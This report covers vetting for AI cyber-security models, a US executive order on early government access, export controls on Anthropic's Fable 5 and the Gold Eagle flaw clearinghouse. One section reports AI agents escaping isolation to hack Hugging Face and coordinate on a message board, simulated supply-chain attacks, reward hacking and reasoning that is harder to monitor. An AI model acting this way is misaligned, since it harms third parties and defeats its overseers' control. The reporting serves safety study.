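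Equal vetting has some appeal because a small state can apply without ties to the White House, and OpenAI doesn't have to judge which public bodies matter most. But it also means that a team guarding a million people's tax records gets no priority over a company that wants to test its shopping app. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the approach would let organisations such as local water utilities use advanced tools. They could apply, but many would need help to meet the conditions and act on the results. OpenAI has since announced $1 billion in credits for essential services, which addresses the price.

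OpenAI now has separate application forms for individuals, companies and governments, though the checks may not differ. At a company, an employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. One approval covers both ChatGPT and the API, the connection through which a customer's own software uses a model. A government would presumably follow a similar route and have to prove its identity, confirm that its staff use phishing-resistant login methods, and promise to do only authorised work. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required people with individual accounts to use hardware security keys, small devices that they plug in or tap to log in.

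Once approved, the team must switch the model on for the right project and confirm that it works. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most organisations to begin with Blue and to prepare a first task with clear limits. The team might choose the image library described earlier, whose maintainers have just released a patch. The model could search the state's code for copies of the library, write a trial exploit and run it against an isolated copy of the licensing website, before and after the update. If the exploit works before the update and fails afterwards, the team has decent evidence that the patch works.

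The team would probably need Red, which requires separate approval, to attack the live website as an intruder would. All Red customers can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but access to GPT-6 Cyber has a further condition. Even with Red, the team would need the small city's permission to test its planning portal, because the state doesn't own it.

### The cost of a stricter check

Any check makes two kinds of error: it lets in some people it should keep out, and it refuses some honest applicants. Suppose that N people apply and a share b of them are bad actors. The check catches a share c of the bad actors and refuses a share r of the honest applicants. Then

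bad actors admitted = N × b × (1 − c)

honest applicants refused = N × (1 − b) × r

This example assumes 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 (1 percent) intend harm. The error rates below are invented, only to show how the numbers change as the check becomes stricter.

| Hypothetical check | Bad actors caught | Honest applicants refused | Bad actors admitted | Honest defenders refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
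| Light | 70% | 2% | 30 | 198 |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 10 | 990 |
| Strict | 98% | 30% | 2 | 2,970 |

Moving from the light check to the medium one keeps out 20 more bad actors but turns away 792 more honest defenders, about 40 for each bad actor. The next step keeps out only eight more bad actors and turns away another 1,980 honest defenders, about 250 for each bad actor. Because bad actors are rare among applicants, even the medium check overall turns away 11 honest defenders for every bad actor it keeps out.

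Whether 250 is too many depends on what one bad actor could do with the access, which is also the best argument for having tiers. The light check may well be enough for Blue, which hardly helps with advanced attacks. The strict check is easier to justify for a model that can write exploits for unknown flaws, because a single criminal could use it to damage thousands of organisations.

The real situation is probably worse than the table shows, in two ways. First, the most dangerous applicants will prepare for the check, perhaps by setting up a plausible company, so it will catch a smaller share of them than of amateurs. They may also skip the application and steal an approved user's account, which is why OpenAI cares so much about login security. Second, a strict check is unlikely to refuse honest applicants at random. A bank can produce an administrator, managed devices and a lawyer within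 the day, while a volunteer who maintains the image library may have none of these.

Wrongful refusals hinder defenders. Commenting on the August launch in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said Blue fixed a gap that had left responders at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, unable to use frontier models during a break-in. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers still find Blue too restrictive and say its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. These researchers have an interest in getting more access, but OpenAI's own figure of 2 percent supports them on advanced work.

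### Agents that exceed their permission

The attackers at Hugging Face were OpenAI's own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, they escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of the site. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees later told a security conference that the agents had created a message board and posted information on it about vulnerabilities they had found. OpenAI was still investigating when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, but said that this model had not taken part.

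No identity check would have prevented this, because the people running the test were OpenAI's own staff and none of them had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. The same thing could happen to an honest customer. The state's agent might be testing the licensing website when it finds a contractor's password in a settings file. Using the password to enter the contractor's network may be the quickest way to complete the task, and unless something stops the agent, the state will have broken into a company's computers.

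AISI found related behaviour when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its task to try to tamper with software that other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also describes gaps in monitoring that independent tests found. Gooding wrote it for Socket, a security company that had received some of OpenAI's grant credits, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

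OpenAI's own tests gave more favourable but mixed results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by GPT-5.6 Sol. But Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that under some adversarial conditions Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning, the working notes a model produces before it acts. If those notes are less reliable, a supervisor has to depend more on watching the commands themselves, and an attack may have begun by the time the supervisor sees them.

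### What OpenAI changed in GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with further training in finding and exploiting flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, one of the model's main aims is to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI did part of the training in a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, and Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had worked on getting the model to follow instructions about what it should and should not touch. OpenAI had also tried to reduce "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend.

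To measure the result, OpenAI used a honeypot, a tempting service that the model could exploit but had no permission to touch. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber touched the honeypot in 0.07 percent of runs without safety instructions, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did not touch it in any run.

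That is a large improvement, but a low failure rate matters less when a customer runs an agent very often. If each run independently carries a risk p of going out of bounds, the chance of at least one such event in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a rate of 0.07 percent per run, the chance of at least one failure reaches about one half after 1,000 runs. At the older model's rate, it takes 13 runs. Real jobs may be safer, because most don't include bait and OpenAI tells customers to use the safety instructions. They may also be less safe, because OpenAI trained the model on a simulation of one famous escape, and it may have learned to avoid that type of situation better than others. OpenAI cautioned in a September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

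OpenAI also added protections outside the model. It monitors for actions that exceed a user's authorisation and blocks some requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. It has strengthened its defences against stolen credentials, and by default the model accepts API requests only from networks the customer has had approved, so a thief can't use a stolen access key from an unapproved network. OpenAI also recommends that customers run agents in isolated environments and have a person oversee high-risk work. In its own controlled tests, however, GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched its software and tightened its network restrictions. State agencies may need more than an ordinary virtual machine to contain such models.

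Outsiders have confirmed some of what the model can do. Mozilla rated 81 of the Firefox flaws the model found as high severity, and Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said it had helped ship fixes to millions of users. Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, put one of OpenAI's models on a mock power-plant network, where it found two zero-days in software for managing protective equipment. Dragos is a partner of OpenAI, so this isn't a fully independent test. Before GPT-6 Cyber existed, Irregular tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

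OpenAI says its researchers used the model to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The work reportedly cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per flaw. Reports differ on how many of the flaws found with the model have been fixed. Johnson reports that all the flaws OpenAI presented had been patched, but Help Net Security says only that Mozilla had fixed "many" of those in Firefox. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* counts 304 critical findings that OpenAI had sent to maintainers with proposed patches, which does not mean the flaws had been fixed.

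The evidence that GPT-6 Cyber respects its limits comes from OpenAI's own tests, and IBTimes Australia described independent verification at the launch as limited. Finding more flaws in Firefox is not evidence that an agent will leave a neighbouring system alone. To check that, an outside body would have to give the model realistic jobs with new opportunities to overstep its limits, and record every system it touched. Until then, a state team would be wise to follow Goller's advice and enforce the boundary in its own network. If the agent's machine has no route to the contractor's systems and no passwords that work there, the team depends much less on the agent obeying its limits.

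## The US order on early access and the restriction on Fable 5

Anthropic picked the members of Glasswing itself, and OpenAI wrote its own rules for applicants. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in deciding who could use such models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models and to work with it to choose the first outside users. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

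The government was already testing some models before their release. In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, and that developers also supplied versions with weaker safeguards. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and Commerce disagreed over who should do this work; the order gave the most important decision to the NSA.

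### The order, clause by clause

The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 contains the early-access scheme, and Section 2 covers a clearinghouse for software flaws, help for local bodies and a search for grant money.

Clause (a) of section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the defence department. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored.

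Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected to this part. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). He reads the order correctly, but it attaches no duties to the label. The label would matter more if customers or other agencies began to treat it as a warning.

Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", under conditions that protect the company's secrets. The 30 days count back from the planned release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. The developer can also work with the government to choose the partners, with the aim of making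 critical infrastructure more secure. There is no rule for settling a disagreement, for example if the company wants to include a hospital chain and the government prefers a bank.

Clause (c) bars reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck argues that the president had little choice, because no existing national-security law offers an obvious basis for forcing companies to submit their models. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes him calling voluntary review the "legal ceiling" unless Congress acts. But the clause applies only to "this section", so it leaves the government's powers under other laws untouched, and the Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

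Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model and wants its first outside users to start on 1 May 2027. The dates below are invented, but the 30-day gap is the longest the order provides for.

| Date | Step | Rule in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer asks whether the model is covered | Voluntary, with no deadline for an answer |
| 20 March | The NSA's director decides that it is | Classified threshold, after consulting other officials |
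| 1 April | The government gets access | Voluntary, up to 30 days before other partners |
| April | Developer and government agree on a list of partners | Voluntary, with no published criteria |
| 1 May | The partners start using the model | No government approval needed |
| 1 June | The public gets the model | No date or waiting period |

The company can drop out at any point. Section 3 gives the government no power to extend the 30 days or forbid the release on 1 May, and includes no procedure for handling a serious problem that testers find on 29 April. The company also decides whether and when to release the model to the public.

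### A framework that few people have seen

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later the White House said the framework was complete, but did not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Semafor had reported that morning that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, which may mean that the final version differed from the draft.

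The White House had no plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People who attended the briefings or heard about them told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, and several offices would share the review. The sources could not say who the trusted partners would be, or whether a foreign government could become one.

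The framework would also limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would limit companies' use of unreleased models in their own work, which is common. An unreleased OpenAI model was among those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

It is less clear which companies have joined. Nolan reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that does not mean they have handed over any models. Anthropic had made the most specific public promise. On 30 June it committed to giving the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, with its own engineers working alongside the testers. The closest thing to joint selection that is publicly visible is the shared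 review of applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, but it is unclear whether this falls under the framework.

"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland on 27 August. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), he would not name the companies in talks with the agency or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. "Access" could mean an account on a company's service, a copy inside a government network or temporary use for security tests. His remarks are good evidence that the agency wants broad access, but they don't show that the early-access scheme was running. Under a separate national security directive from June, intelligence and defence agencies also had to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, so the NSA had reasons to seek them outside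 the scheme.

The public may be getting less information from American tests. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that, soon after the order, CAISI was told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo reports that CAISI was expected to keep testing for the government's own use. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, which does not explain why CAISI should stop publishing.

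### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave a small number of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, including Anthropic's own employees, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone's access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)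 confirmed that its other models were unaffected, so Glasswing members could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. Defense One later reported that parts of the NSA also lost Mythos 5 for a time.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models, including some much weaker ones, and said they could do the same.

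Other accounts describe a far more serious bypass. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting of a concern that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find zero-days and write working exploits. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder account, but it named eight models, including a small one of its own, that it said could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anyone with the Amazon report could check that claim.

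#### Is a reply from a chatbot an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The letter relied on two legal grounds. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used this power before. The second was a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation fits poorly with a restriction broad enough to cover, for example, a Canadian accountant.

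It isn't obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable send it text and get text back. They never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The bureau itself said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce may not already have had it.

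Commerce's best argument would probably be that enough access to a model might transfer some of its technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay in Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The rule on foreigners inside the United States excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. The mere possibility of copying therefore seems a weak basis for the restriction. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the restriction. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

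#### How the restriction ended

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. He exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that he credited the company with "significant progress" in his letter, but that it was unclear what Anthropic had had to do.

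On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. The licence requirement had lasted 18 days, six times as long as the model had been publicly available beforehand. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Another developer in the same position could not learn from either phrase what it would have to fix.

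Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose weakness had apparently prompted the shutdown. The testers may not have been consulted beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

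The power to stop a release quickly could still be useful. If a jailbreak gave hundreds of millions of users the full abilities of Mythos, a month of consultation would be far too slow, and Anthropic expects someone to find a jailbreak that broad eventually. But officials need some way to tell such a case from a minor one. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun to draft a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It would consider how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure, because weaker models could do the same.

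### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

The government's influence over access next affected AISI. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that this could be a one-off decision rather than a policy, since AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

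Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* also quotes the official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch, so the policy could have applied to that model only if American testers had gone first.

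The official's reason makes sense for a short delay. If a model can break into federal networks, the US government would want to fix those networks before more people have access to it. But AISI's tests could also help American defenders, and it is unclear from the reports how long the US review would take. With an open-ended wait, AISI could easily end up testing the model only after its release.

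On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported the change the same day. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the agreement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it was again testing OpenAI's newest models, but not whether it had access to this one before release.

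### Whether the government should help to choose

Governments know things about attackers and victims that a developer can't easily learn. The NSA may know which American networks foreign hackers are trying to enter, and CISA should know better than Anthropic which water plants or hospitals are hardest to do without. An operator with few customers might deserve early access because it is a target or because it provides an essential service. The month of government access would also let agencies scan their own systems first, which seems worthwhile after CISA had to wait nine weeks for Mythos Preview. However, the order refers only to access for "the Federal Government", so it doesn't guarantee that CISA will get a model at the same time as the NSA.

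Secrecy makes these advantages hard to verify. There are good reasons to classify the benchmark, because developers could train models to do well or badly on published tests, and the tests might reveal what the NSA can do. Those reasons do not apply to the list of partners.

A rural utility can't ask for early access if it doesn't know what would qualify it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". A White House official told Axios that the administration had no duty to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. The order's text imposes no such duty, but the official's statement doesn't explain what harm publication would do.

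European law takes a more open approach. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that published articles of the AI Act let the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. But the analysis also finds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. They may cooperate more readily with an agency that has promised to keep their secrets and can't fine them, so giving up some openness might improve access.

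Some smaller developers worry about favouritism. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and some smaller firms fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models. RUSI adds that giving the government early access can help a developer win public contracts. The White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But without a list of participants or criteria, excluded companies can't tell whether they were treated fairly.

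Excluding open-weight models could help or hurt their makers. It spares them a review, and Axios' sources said the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release. This fits the position of national cyber director Sean Cairncross, who wants the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that trail the American leaders most closely. The government can still download and test those after release, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but it gets no head start over attackers who download them the same day.

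The effect of delay is easier to estimate. If a 30-day review delays trusted partners' access while open-weight developers keep working at the same pace, it uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the defenders' lead of 4 to 7 months. The loss is smaller if the company would have spent that month on its own safety tests, or if rivals learn mainly by studying the model after its release. The delay is probably worthwhile if agencies use the month to patch their systems, but not if they only produce a classified score.

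The NSA's work as a spy agency creates a conflict of interest, because a flaw is useful for spying only while it is unpatched. Citing New York Times reporting from August, Defense One says the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Section 3 doesn't specify what the agency must do with a flaw it finds during the 30 days. Kosiba said people would always check that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law, but a lawful decision to keep a flaw secret would still leave hospitals with that flaw in their systems exposed. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the oversight instead. That would reduce the conflict, though the civilian testers would still need the NSA's knowledge of attackers.

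The Fable 5 letter also casts doubt on how voluntary the scheme can be. On 26 June, while Fable was still switched off, OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI called this a "short-term step". Four days later, Anthropic promised the government early access in the same post that announced the end of the controls. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it might well have made similar promises without the letter. Still, as RUSI puts it, "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime".

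The administration denies that it is holding the industry back. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, said in June that the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to write the procedure into law and base it on technical facts. Such a law would openly make part of the scheme compulsory. It could also require officials to give reasons and let a company challenge them, protections Anthropic could not count on when the letter arrived on a Friday evening.

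## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for AI-found flaws

When many defenders run the same models on the same software, they find the same flaws. A bank, a state security team and a cloud company might all scan the same image library in the same week, and each might report the same miscalculated image size to the library's maintainers. The three teams have then duplicated each other's work, and the maintainers have to read three reports about one flaw. Meanwhile, a less popular library inside water-treatment controllers may not be scanned at all.

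Executive Order 14409, which set up the early-access scheme, also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for such reports. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, promising to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". It said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports and deciding which were most urgent.

### The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War

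The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to take part. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that the order created no reporting requirement. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm flaws, decide which need fixing first, help distribute the patches, and stop participants from scanning the same software twice.

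CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). It is unusual for a finance ministry to manage a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury was probably chosen because it already works closely with large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos.

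CISA contributes its coordinated disclosure programme, which had been connecting people who find flaws with software makers long before 2026. Under the order, the Department of War takes part through the director of the NSA (Mayer Brown, 2026). The NSA can presumably identify which products foreign hackers are studying, but it has the conflict of interest described earlier, because it may want to use a flaw for spying.

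One existing rule reduces that conflict. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, US agencies decide whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it secret. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the process's charter exempts reports that outsiders send to that programme, so the spy agencies get no vote on whether the maker hears about those flaws. The exemption is older than Gold Eagle. It should protect a report from the bank, but it is less clear whether it covers flaws that government engineers find themselves when they scan software for Gold Eagle.

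The White House did not name the companies taking part. In *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), SC Media expected Anthropic to be one of them, and officials told reporters they would use Mythos to look for flaws. Gold Eagle was not open to the public at first, and the law firm McDonald Hopkins wrote in *Gold Eagle Initiative* that it was unclear whether anyone besides government and infrastructure operators would ever be able to use it.

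### The path of a report

In a fact sheet on 14 August, CISA described Gold Eagle as software that takes in AI-generated reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that pass become cases in VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. VINCE is a secure website where the finder, the maker and a coordinator can discuss a flaw in private. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University runs it with CISA's sponsorship, and analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center have traditionally handled the cases.

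Suppose the bank, the state team and the cloud company all send their reports on the image library to Gold Eagle. At intake, each has to give the product, the affected versions, a technical description and, ideally, a trial exploit. The CERT Coordination Center already asks for these details in its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

The clearinghouse next has to recognise that the three reports describe one flaw. This is difficult because the bank may have sent an image that crashes the program, while the state team named the line of code that miscalculates the size. Software can compare the crashes and the code involved, but two different flaws can be in the same function. If the clearinghouse mistakenly merges reports of different flaws, the maintainers fix one and never hear about the other.

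The next step is to validate the flaw by running the trial exploit on a clean copy of the library. If the exploit works, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE, and a coordinator contacts the maintainers. The coordinator can also bring in companies whose products contain the library, so they can prepare their own updates before the flaw becomes public.

CISA works with the makers on a patch, then gives users some time to install it before publishing an advisory. If a maker doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to make contact, half the customary 90 days, even if there is no patch. The threat of publication is probably the strongest pressure the disclosure programme can put on a private company, but carrying it out is risky because attackers will read the advisory too.

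The least finished part of Gold Eagle at launch was the system for warning operators. Officials said they were still building a way to tell affected organisations about flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. With an early warning, a small city could, for example, turn off image uploads until the patch arrives. But thousands of cities may run a portal with the same library, and one careless recipient could leak the flaw.

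The route has changed since August. CISA scheduled a replacement platform, VINCE-NT, to launch on 17 September (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). People could still write to Carnegie Mellon's analysts on the old site, but after 17 November anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report had to use VINCE-NT, where CISA would handle all its cases. This seems to shift work from the university to CISA.

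Having two reporting channels may also cause problems. CISA told people to keep submitting "traditional" reports through VINCE and to send AI-generated ones through Gold Eagle. But most researchers now use a model for part of their work, and the same flaw could easily be reported through both channels. The clearinghouse will miss some duplicates unless it compares the two sets of reports.

#### How it fits with the public lists of flaws

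The United States already supports two well-known catalogues of vulnerabilities, the CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database. The standards agency NIST runs the database, which adds severity scores and other information to the CVE entries. Both catalogues mainly cover flaws that are already public, whereas Gold Eagle handles flaws before they are made public.

When CISA publishes a flaw reported through its disclosure programme, it assigns a CVE identifier, and the flaw should then enter the national database. CISA also keeps a much shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The White House had not explained how Gold Eagle would work with the disclosure programme, the database or the catalogue, according to Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative*, a legal commentary from the summer. If Gold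 Eagle issues its own urgency ratings, a hospital could receive one rating from the clearinghouse and a different one from the national database.

#### Advice without orders

Gold Eagle cannot require companies to report the flaws they find with Mythos. It also cannot compel software companies to write patches, volunteer maintainers to answer emails, or system owners to install fixes.

CISA has a separate power to give orders to federal departments. After the executive order, it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines as short as three days for the most critical flaws. The city would get only a recommendation for its planning portal.

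### A hypothetical backlog

The effect of removing duplicates depends on how much of the makers' time those duplicates waste. The numbers below are invented and cover all the affected makers as if they were one team.

Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive each week. Of these, 400 are duplicates and 200 are false alarms, which leaves 400 real, distinct flaws. The makers have 50 engineers who each work 40 hours, or 2,000 hours a week in total. It takes one hour to check a report, whether or not it turns out to be useful, and five hours to write and test a fix. If n reports reach the makers each week, then

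fixes per week = (2,000 − n) / 5

queue after ten weeks = 10 × (real flaws per week − fixes per week)

| Hypothetical case | Reports reaching makers each week | Real flaws each week | Fixes each week | Queue after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clearinghouse | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Duplicates removed | 600 | 400 | 280 | 1,200 |
| Duplicates and false alarms removed | 400 | 400 | 320 | 800 |
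| Same screening, but discoveries double | 800 | 800 | 240 | 5,600 |

A central body can screen reports once for everybody. Removing duplicates cuts the queue by 40 percent, and removing false alarms as well cuts it by 60 percent. But the queue still grows every week, because even with perfect screening the makers receive reports of 400 real flaws and can fix only 320. If better models then double the number of discoveries, the queue becomes nearly three times as long as it was without a clearinghouse.

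On the same numbers, the makers would need 75 engineers to keep up with 400 flaws a week without screening, which is 25 more than they have. With perfect screening they would need 60. The clearinghouse would therefore save them from hiring 15 engineers, but somebody would still have to pay for the other ten.

The example assumes that screening causes no delay. If 600 distinct reports come in each week and the clearinghouse's analysts can check only 500, 1,000 reports will be waiting after ten weeks, and a new one will wait about two weeks before the software's maker hears about it. Reporting a flaw directly to the maker avoids this wait but may send the maker another duplicate.

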